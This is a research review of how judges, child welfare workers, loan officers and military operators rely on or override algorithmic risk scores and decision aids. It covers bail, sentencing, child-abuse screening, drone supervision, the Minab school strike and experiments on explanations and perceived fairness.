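Judges and child welfare workers have to answer for decisions such as releasing a defendant or not investigating a family, unlike experiment participants who dismiss an imaginary teacher. Researchers have studied how these professionals use real decision aids, mostly through court and agency records. The records show when someone departed from an aid's advice, but almost never what that person thought of the aid.

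### How a risk score reaches a judge

Most of the court tools in these studies are simpler than modern machine-learning models. Their designers analyse past cases to find which facts about a defendant predict a new arrest or a missed court date, then give each fact a point value.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky set bail between 2011 and 2013. After an arrest, a court employee interviewed the defendant and added up points for yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The employee then phoned a judge to describe the case, and could mention the risk level. The judge set bail within a few minutes.

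The judge heard the risk level but not the points behind it. A judge with only that information has little chance of noticing that a tool treats one group unfairly, so any suspicion of bias would probably come from elsewhere, such as the news.

### Bail in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail (a sum the defendant must post to leave jail) for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of cases. The state calculated risk levels as before, and judges could already ask for them, so the recommendation itself gave judges no new information about a defendant.

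The recommendation still changed judges' decisions. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as a comparison group. Decisions without money bail rose by half among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that rise may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level, as they had previously done in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

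Albright's explanation is that judges relied on the tool more because following it had made them less exposed to blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature that made it. This explanation does not require any change in judges' trust in the tool's predictions. Albright did not ask the judges about trust or bias.

In slides on the same research, Albright compares what judges did with what would have happened if the risk levels had decided every case.

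| Share of defendants given no money bail | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If risk levels had decided | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| Judges' actual decisions | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

Judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Judges whose caseload had a 10 percentage point higher share of Black defendants also responded less to the recommendation, by 3.8 points, or about a quarter of the average effect.

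Megan Stevenson, who has also studied the Kentucky reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. That would be selective adherence, but judges may instead have believed that the tool underestimated Black defendants' risk, which is a form of perceived bias, or expected more blame for releasing a Black defendant. All three explanations are inferred from the same decisions.

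### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies, a score below a cut-off led to a recommendation against jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, since the two groups should be nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges used the score, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one.

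Stevenson and Doleac suggest two ways beliefs about racial bias could lead judges to override the tool. Judges might doubt a low-risk label more when the defendant is Black, or they might think the tool is biased against Black defendants and compensate with leniency.

The data support neither idea well. Among people with low scores, judges were about equally lenient to Black and white defendants. Among people with high scores, 16% avoided jail or prison, and judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare a Black defendant than a white defendant with a similar score. Compensation would have had the opposite effect. But some judges may have compensated while others were harsher, and the average would not show either.

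Across the state, racial gaps in sentencing did not measurably change after the tool was introduced, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the gap widened, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

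The clearest overrides involved age. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises their risk scores, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides the tool for this reason may still consider it accurate. In the paper's 2024 published version, Stevenson and Doleac describe the pattern of overrides as a sign that judges had goals other than those the tool was designed to serve.

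### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

Judges in a large mid-Atlantic city get more information than judges in Kentucky did. Their report gives two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, and details the tool does not use, such as the defendant's race and whether the defendant is homeless. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 of these judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

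To find out whether these overrides improved decisions, the researchers had to separate judges' skill from their leniency. For example, if a judge released 90 of 100 defendants, the researchers compared misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among those 90 with misconduct among the 90 the tool ranked as lowest risk. A judge who agreed with the tool's ranking but wanted to release more people would have the same misconduct rate as the tool. A judge who disagreed with the ranking would have a lower or higher rate, depending on whether the judge or the tool predicted misconduct more accurately.

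By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and the other 10% did better. Of all the judges, 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues also compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the tool would have had. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so people who narrow a tool's racial gap do not necessarily make worse predictions.

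Judges made some harsh overrides for reasons unrelated to the defendant or the tool. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, judges became more likely to override recommendations to release other people. The override rate rose by about 11 percentage points for non-white defendants and did not rise for white ones. The judges had learned nothing new about the tool's scores, although the overrides alone might suggest that they had begun to distrust its scores for non-white defendants.

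The researchers surveyed 28 of the judges about the importance of 19 factors, including race, in setting bail. They did not ask whether the judges thought the tool was biased.

A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes one by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a pretrial risk score only in randomly chosen cases. Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and little effect on racial differences in them. The trial is good evidence about this one judge, but it does not show why the score made so little difference. A judge might ignore a score because it seems biased or inaccurate, or because it usually confirms what the judge already thinks.

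### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

The closest field evidence on perceived bias comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, child welfare workers there have used a predictive tool when deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses public records to predict whether the agency will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the family again. The worker who handles the call sees a single score from 1 to 20, based on the highest prediction for any child in the family. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

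A technical fault made some of the early scores wrong. The tool often recorded a zero for something that was in the family's records, although the resulting error in the score was usually small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017 and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken.

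Workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Among calls whose correct score would have required a supervisor's approval to drop, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. They investigated 66% of the calls that the tool flagged as needing this approval, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

They were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. The table shows calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

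| | Investigated | Received services, of those investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All other calls | About 30% | 15% |

The second column suggests that the workers had good reason to investigate, because the social workers who later visited these families opened a case more often. But it covers only investigated families, so it cannot show how many children the workers missed. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated calls with these scores less often only when the displayed score was near the top of the scale.

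The workers apparently corrected the scores without discovering the fault, much like the participants in the German hiring experiment. They could still check the family's records and consider what the caller had said, so a low score for a family with a long history would have looked odd. The fault was also easier to correct than many biases would be, because the right information was on another screen. If a tool gives too much weight to an accurately recorded fact, a worker cannot look up the right answer.

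De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating these decisions as a measure of trust. The score covers only some of what matters, and workers must also consider whether the agency has investigated recently and how many cases it can handle.

### What child welfare workers did about racial gaps

Introducing the tool did not change racial gaps much. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated a slightly smaller share of Black children's cases and a slightly larger share of white children's. Among calls with the highest corrected scores, investigations increased for both groups, slightly more for white children. Workers did not investigate these calls more often when the family lived in a poorer neighbourhood.

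Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the tool had made the decisions alone, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the workers' actual decisions. The county then sent them updated data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every quantitative analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and again concluded that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers did.

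This is consistent with the small changes that De-Arteaga and colleagues found. If workers only partly followed the tool, and resisted it most where it would have widened the gap, introducing it would have changed the gap very little.

The comparison is limited because the tool never made decisions alone. Researchers have to invent a rule for turning its scores into decisions, and a different rule could produce a different gap. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, because workers could narrow it by sparing Black families needless investigations, by overlooking Black children in danger, or by investigating more white families.

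Cheng and colleagues also interviewed workers about how they used the tool, and concluded that workers reduced the disparity by assessing each family's situation as a whole and adjusting for the tool's limitations. Someone who adjusts for a limitation believes that the tool errs predictably, which is perceived bias in the broad sense. But workers can reduce a racial disparity without believing that the tool treats Black families unfairly, which is a narrower and more serious charge.

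Suppose the tool gives high scores to families with long records at public agencies, and Black families in the county have longer records on average. A worker who thinks that old records say little about a child's safety today will discount some of those scores. The worker will therefore investigate fewer Black families, perhaps without thinking about race.

Interviews also cannot establish that the workers with the lowest opinions of the tool overrode it most. Researchers would have to match each worker's opinion to that worker's decisions to establish this, preferably recording the opinion first.

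De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Anna Brown and colleagues, who found that people affected by child welfare agencies based their judgments of these tools partly on a general distrust of the system. The study is evidence about perceived fairness but not about reliance, because families do not decide whether to follow the score.

A more recent experiment found that a tool can also correct workers' decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that giving child protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among children with low scores. The estimates are imprecise, but at face value they suggest the disparity may have disappeared. The paper proposes that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

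Workers in Allegheny reduced the disparities a tool would have produced, while the tool in this experiment reduced disparities in workers' decisions. Both can happen if people and tools make different mistakes. Perceived bias may have played no role in the experiment, because workers need only believe a low score is right to follow it. But the workers told the researchers that they wanted greater equality, which could have made them more willing to accept scores that promoted it.

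### Lending, hiring and medicine

Loan officers can also improve on an accurate tool by overriding it in the right cases. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu described a field experiment in which researchers varied whether loan officers could see the main factors behind the tool's recommendation. Officers who could see these factors did not disagree with the tool much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree.

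Most of the useful overrides came when the tool's stated reasons seemed to contradict one another. Too much disagreement with the tool made decisions worse. Lu therefore attributes the improvement to noticing inconsistencies rather than to scepticism about AI.

Lu also calls the resulting decisions fairer, meaning that officers wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. This benefits borrowers, but it does not show that errors became more equal between groups. Lu does not report measuring whether the officers thought the tool was biased.

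In hiring, overrides seem to do more harm. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in which managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. In medicine, they cite a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient. Both results suggest that professionals do not automatically know when to depart from an aid, though neither is about perceived bias.

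### What an override can mean

Suppose a loan officer approves ten applicants from group B whom the aid would have rejected. The loan records would look the same whether the officer had information that the aid lacked, was lenient with everyone, favoured group B, or believed that the aid was biased against group B.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations. A generally lenient officer will also approve more applicants from group A. If the officer has useful private information, the ten borrowers should repay more often than the aid predicted. Favouritism and perceived bias are much harder to tell apart. If the aid does undervalue group B, an officer who favours the group and an officer who is correcting for the bias may approve the same people and get equally good results. Researchers would have to ask the officers for their reasons, and an officer who favours group B has a motive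 to claim to be correcting for bias.

Missing outcomes make even the simpler comparisons difficult. Selective feedback affects researchers as well as users, because court records do not show whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. Angelova and colleagues calculated that if they had simply assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool.

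They were able to get from there to 90% because the court's shift system assigns judges to defendants almost at random, so all the judges see similar people. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and misconduct among the people they release indicates how similar people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. The estimate depends on extending a trend from judges who release many people to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, but several ways of doing this gave similar answers.

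The Allegheny study has no such comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined decisions before and after the tool was introduced, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to any difference. They knew of no change in policy or in the kinds of calls the agency received.

### Trials that follow people over time

Random assignment makes aided and unaided cases comparable, but it creates another problem when the same person decides both. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases may learn which factors affect the scores and apply the same reasoning to the other half. The unaided cases then no longer show how the judge would decide without the tool. Imai and colleagues found no evidence of such spillover in their trial, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance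 and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

They propose randomly assigning people, not cases, to different schedules. Some people always have the aid and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. In the fifth week of such a trial, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

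| Experience with the aid | Correct decisions in week 5 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Has it for the first time | 78% |
| Has had it every week | 73% |
| Had it every week until now | 66% |

The immediate effect of the aid is a gain of 8 percentage points (78 − 70). The habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is a loss of 5 points (73 − 78). The overall gain is therefore 3 points. A simpler trial that compared people who always have the aid with people who never do would measure only this overall gain. The last row shows what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. People who lose the aid do 4 points worse than people who never had it, so using it seems to have weakened their own judgement.

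A loss from habituation could mean that people have begun to follow the aid without thinking, or that they have become sceptical and ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which. Counting how often people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice would also help, but it would not show whether those who ignore the aid think it is unfair or unreliable.

Researchers could adapt this design to study perceived bias by asking participants each week whether the aid treats any group unfairly, and by calculating the effects separately for each group. If loan officers come to believe an aid is biased against group B and start overriding it only for that group, the habituation effect should differ between the groups. The questions might make people suspicious, so a random half of the participants should get them only at the end.

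The design also needs many participants. A five-week study requires ten different schedules, so it needs at least ten people, and the version that Wang and Baiocchi recommend needs more. A city with 62 bail judges could run such a study, unlike a court with only one.

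## Human-machine teams in defence and other safety-critical work

A judge or child welfare worker can usually disregard a score and read the file, but an air-defence operator may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. The aid keeps classifying other aircraft while the operator decides. Researchers describe such an operator as part of a human-machine team, in which people and automated systems share a task and depend on each other's work.

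Working with an aid continuously leaves people less time to reconsider a decision. *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters* describes drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and propose actions, such as confirming a target, so crews must decide more often and under time pressure. According to *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), pilots with an intelligent autopilot must divide their attention between monitoring it and their other tasks. People in these jobs seldom form an unaided first answer, so researchers often cannot calculate a switching rate or a weight of advice.

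It is also harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. The operator depends on the people who collected the data, tested the aid and chose its settings, and they may assume that the operator will catch any mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. An error in the aid started the chain of failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse.

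### How human and machine biases reinforce each other

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review written with military operations in mind, has a chapter on bias in human-AI teams. It notes that people often assume AI will reduce human bias, but that nobody had yet shown this in complex real-world settings. Some evidence has appeared since, including the 2025 experiment in which a risk score reduced racial disparities in child protection workers' decisions.

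The committee lists human biases such as anchoring (staying too close to the first answer one sees) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports that answer). Machine bias can come from the choice and labelling of data, designers' decisions about the algorithm, and the way people interpret its output. One check of ten widely used datasets found that an average of 3.4% of the labels were wrong. An aid can also be biased towards the situations it was trained on. An aid trained on one adversary's tactics will do poorly against another adversary, and a user in a hurry may not know this.

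These biases can reinforce each other in a team because each side's bias changes what the other sees next. Suppose analysts who label images for an aid are too quick to mark pickup trucks in one region as hostile, and the aid learns to do the same. An operator later sees a truck already labelled "hostile", starts from that answer, and looks for details that fit. If the operator's decision then becomes training data, the next version of the aid will learn the same bias from both the analysts and the operator.

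The committee objects to relying on human oversight mainly because the human check is not independent. Suppose an aid and an operator each miss 10% of hostile aircraft when working alone. If they search separately and their errors are unrelated, the team will miss only 1%. But if the operator sees the aid's answer first and accepts half of its misses, the team will miss 5%. If the operator always accepts the aid's answer, the team will miss 10%, the same as the aid alone.

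Research on older systems suggests that teams can do even worse than this. In a 1995 study, image analysts given recommendations by an automatic target recognition system rarely did better than either the analysts or the system alone. In a 2005 study, air traffic controllers did better alone than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between flights. The committee also cites three studies from 1994 to 2001 to show that people are 30% to 60% more likely to err when an aid is wrong than when they have no aid, though it does not say whether these are relative increases or percentage points.

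These studies examine wrong recommendations, few of which came from machine learning. They are good evidence that people adopt an aid's errors, but they do not show that human and machine biases amplify each other over time. The National Academies list that interaction as a research gap. The later experiments on feedback between people and AI partly fill it, but they did not use military tasks or trained operators.

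### Whether people trust machine teammates less than human ones

An operator who distrusted machines would be less likely to adopt their errors. In *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, a 2023 review from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, Dreslin and Baweja tried to explain why people often trust machine teammates less than human ones even when the machine is more accurate. They looked for experiments since 2010 that had varied the performance of a machine-learning or similar aid and measured trust, reliability or performance, but only three met their criteria.

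| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Over 2,000 | Forecast student performance or airline passenger rankings | People preferred human forecasts with 15% to 97% more error |
| 2019 | 30 | Sort good drinking glasses from faulty ones | Trust began below the aid's accuracy, but people came to trust it too much |
| 2020 | 175 | Compare images | People mostly judged advice well, but accepted wrong advice that looked convincing |

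Only the 2015 experiment, which popularised algorithm aversion, supports the premise that people trust machines less. The other two found some over-trust. Other evidence is also mixed. People trusted human experts more on loans and X-rays, but followed GPT-5 more than a human adviser.

Dreslin and Baweja also analysed 46 comments from eight laboratory employees who had rated answers from a language model. The employees complained about wrong answers, unnecessary information, and claims they could not compare with their own knowledge. After seeing several "near correct" answers, one employee asked how someone who had seen only one would "know to be suspicious". Anyone who sees too few of an aid's decisions to recognise a pattern of bias has the same problem.

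Dreslin and Baweja use this material to propose three reasons for lower trust in machines. People cannot credit a machine with goodwill or integrity, so they judge it only on ability and predictability. They blame machines readily, either because they expect perfection or because doing so relieves them of guilt. They also have less experience of forming quick working relationships with machines than with people.

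These hypotheses are plausible, but three experiments and comments from eight people are not enough to establish them. I am especially wary of the recommendation to raise trust by making algorithms more humanlike. In two of the three experiments, people accepted bad advice, and making the algorithms more humanlike could make that worse.

### Robots that fail and robots that cheat

*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises a series of US Air Force Research Laboratory studies that tested whether people judge robots only on ability and predictability or also on how selfish the robots seem. The studies involved 953 people online and 204 in person. Gene Alarcon later co-wrote the theory that trust in machine learning depends first on performance.

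Participants played a five-round game for real money. In each round, they could lend a partner between $1 and $7. The partner ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes and then sent money back. Some participants thought their partner was a person, and others thought it was a humanlike robot. In fact, the researchers had recorded the partner's moves in advance.

The partner behaved well in the first two rounds and then returned only half of the loan in the third and fourth. The loss was always the same, but the reason for it varied:

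- **Poor ability:** the partner ran into buildings and collected too few boxes.
- **Lack of integrity:** the partner collected enough boxes but broke its promise and kept most of the money.
- **Lack of benevolence:** the partner went mainly for red boxes, whose value it did not have to share.

In the in-person study that compared all three faults, people thought worse of the robot than of the human after poor ability or a lack of benevolence. After a broken promise, they lowered their ratings of both about equally. People therefore seemed to hold selfishness against a robot, contrary to the idea that they judge machines only on performance.

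People lent less after every kind of fault. Their opinion of the partner depended on whether it was a human or a robot and whether it had failed or cheated, but the drop in lending was apparently about the same in every case. However, the report's discussion states that poor ability had the strongest effect on loans as well as on ratings. Lending the same amount after each fault would be sensible, since each fault cost the participant the same amount.

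In an online version, people's opinion of the human partner fell more steeply than their opinion of the robot, partly reversing the earlier result. People who believed that automation either works perfectly or not at all also lost more faith in the robot's benevolence. The reversal makes it hard to say whether people are generally harsher on robots. People may also respond differently to a robot they meet than to one they only see on a screen.

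### One unreliable drone among several

A military operator may supervise several machines at once, and distrust of one could spread to the others. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. If the effect is strong, one faulty drone could lead a pilot to neglect three that work properly.

Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the same laboratory looked for the effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots. Dolan (2024) describes the experiment in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. In a realistic cockpit simulator, the pilots flew six missions, each with four simulated drones. They watched for errors, reported odd behaviour, and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the missions, one drone was unreliable.

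The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when an unreliable one flew with them. They found the unreliable drone more work to supervise, and reported less workload with drones they trusted more. The researchers also gave the drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to help pilots tell them apart, but this made no detectable difference.

That fits the experiments from the 1990s in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar, independent ones. But 13 pilots are too few to rule out a modest pull-down effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the result. The experiment also tested only failures of performance, and theories of trust predict that distrust will spread further when people see a fault as a sign of bad values.

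### Errors that follow a pattern

Patterns of error can also affect how people supervise a single aid. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, a 2025 paper from the Air Force laboratory, Harris, Capiola and colleagues had 130 people online monitor a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Each of five rounds showed 15 pictures for 18 seconds. The model mislabelled five of them and marked all five with a yellow border to signal low confidence. Participants could correct its labels, and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each picture left with a wrong label.

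For half the participants, the mistakes were all on other small mammals, such as squirrels, which the model had not learned to recognise. For the other half, the mistakes were on cats and dogs.

| Average | Mistakes on other animals | Mistakes on cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| How clear the model's workings seemed (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 2.85 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 3.51 |
| Mistakes corrected, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
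| Time to correct a mistake | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in willingness to rely on the model. People found the model easier to understand when its mistakes had an obvious cause, and corrected them faster, but they corrected slightly fewer. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent, but warn that such a small difference could be due to chance. The two groups saw different pictures as well as different mistakes, which could have affected how many they corrected.

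In this experiment, an easily recognised pattern of errors did not lead to more corrections, although knowing where an aid goes wrong should in theory help people correct it. Some people responded to general distrust of the aid by working harder. One noticed that only the yellow pictures were wrong but "ended up checking all the pictures anyway". Someone with more than 15 pictures to check may not be able to do that.

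### Experience with AI and decisions about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn studied a more obviously military task with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could change their answer.

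The teammate was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The researchers also randomly varied whether its recommendation was correct. Respondents switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed the highly trained human more than the highly trained AI, but preferred the AI when both were still in training.

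The researchers expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. They combined measures of familiarity with AI, factual knowledge of it and experience of using it into an index. The table shows the estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI.

| Measure | People with the least | Peak, in between | People with the most |
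|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion among people with the least background in AI, automation bias among those with a little, and a more balanced approach among those with the most. The peak in the middle group supports their prediction about how often people follow an AI. It is weaker evidence that anyone followed the AI too much, because the switching rate includes both good and bad switches.

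If half of the advice was wrong, respondents would have disagreed with it in about half of the rounds, however skilled they were. Switching in 25% of rounds then means switching in about half of all disagreements, and 16% means about a third. Neither rate is obviously excessive. In five practice rounds without time pressure, respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would have given them 2.5. People who do barely better than chance have good reason to follow a teammate with extensive training, and these respondents could not know that its advice was often wrong.

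Among people who had done poorly in practice, about 50% of switches led to the right answer for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Experience may therefore help people choose when to follow an aid. But the estimates for the most knowledgeable people are uncertain, because only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions entirely correctly.

The respondents were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the respondents are a fair substitute for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft. But trained operators would presumably score higher than 2.65 out of five and have more reason to trust their own judgement.

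### Unreliable machines and unfair ones

In these experiments, researchers never told participants that a machine treated a group unfairly while holding its accuracy constant. The drone malfunctioned, the image classifier mislabelled animals, and the adviser on aircraft was wrong much of the time. The experiment with the selfish robot comes closest, because the researchers separated bad intent from poor performance. But the robot cheated the participant, whereas a biased aid often harms someone other than its user.

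The gap partly reflects what defence researchers have studied. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they had focused less on studying trust in human-machine teams directly than on technical features meant to make systems trustworthy, such as explanations and robustness. It also found less research on trust in AI than on trust in older kinds of automation.

Some of the findings probably still apply to bias. An operator who starts from the aid's answer is likely to adopt its errors, whether they affect everyone or only one group, much as people screening résumés did. The pilots could distrust one drone without distrusting the others, but this ability may transfer less well. Each drone is a separate machine, whereas an aid that misjudges one group's vehicles shows those errors on the same screen as its correct answers.

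No study has tested whether operators would respond to unfairness differently from unreliability. Researchers could adapt the test suggested earlier for hiring aids by comparing an aid whose mistakes fall mostly on one ethnic group's vehicles with an aid that makes the same number of mistakes at random.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an air strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Many of the dead were children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

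US forces have used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the system helped identify priority targets in Iran and choose weapons. In public demonstrations described in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons, and orders the strike.

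Press reports in September, citing Pentagon investigators, attributed the strike on an Iranian primary school to flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. The fullest account cited here is 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. It states that the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier, although satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

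The same officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

The Pentagon has published no findings to check these accounts against. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites Bloomberg reporting that officials intended in October to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the November midterm elections. EconoTimes reported that the inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October. As of mid-October, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

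AI's role in the decision is also unclear. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Retired US general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Both could be true, and automation bias could still have influenced a human's decision.

To establish automation bias, investigators would have to show that staff followed Maven instead of checking evidence they could have checked. Approving the target because Maven had raised no warning would resemble an omission error. But the 2019 warning was outside the main database, so a careful officer who checked that database might have missed it too. Investigators would also need to know whether the officers would have chosen the same target from the same old intelligence without Maven.

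The alleged fault is too much trust in the system, and these accounts also suggest a problem of shared responsibility. If some staff expected the software to catch outdated intelligence, and its maker considered that the military's job, each may have been relying on a check that the other was not making. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone's belief about bias in Maven affected the decision.

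## Tests of ways to correct reliance on biased aids

Making people more suspicious of an aid they rely on too heavily can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. In the earlier example with 40 disagreements, the recruiter switched to the aid's answer 12 times when it was right and 5 times when it was wrong, and made 27 correct decisions. Suppose a warning prevents 6 of the good switches and 3 of the bad ones. The recruiter now resists wrong advice 90% of the time instead of 75%, but makes only 24 correct decisions.

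A remedy should therefore help users reject biased advice and still accept sound advice. Many experiments measure only one of the two.

### Explanations and perceived fairness

Developers and policymakers often hope that explanations will help users notice when an aid is biased. A common kind of explanation highlights the features of a case that most influenced the recommendation. For example, if a hiring aid highlighted "graduated in 1985", a recruiter might suspect that it marks down older applicants.

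Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this hope with 600 people online. Participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for every correct answer. The recommendations came from two real machine-learning models. One could use only words related to the two jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other only words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife".

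The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone saw the same recommendations and only the highlights differed. A third of the participants saw job-related words highlighted, a third saw gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlights. The recommendations were right for eight biographies and wrong for six. Every error followed a stereotype, with the models classifying three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

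| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |

Participants judged the aid's fairness by the words it highlighted. They rated it one point less fair when they saw gendered words highlighted, although its output was equally biased in both versions. A vendor could therefore make a biased aid seem fairer by highlighting only features that look harmless. An aid can also treat women worse without ever using an openly gendered word.

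Participants who thought the aid was less fair relied on it less. Those who rated it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who rated it fairest overrode 31%, a difference of about five percentage points for each point on the fairness scale. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports a similar difference, 4.5 percentage points, between the two groups with highlights. This similarity suggests that perceived unfairness caused the extra overrides. However, participants rated fairness after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

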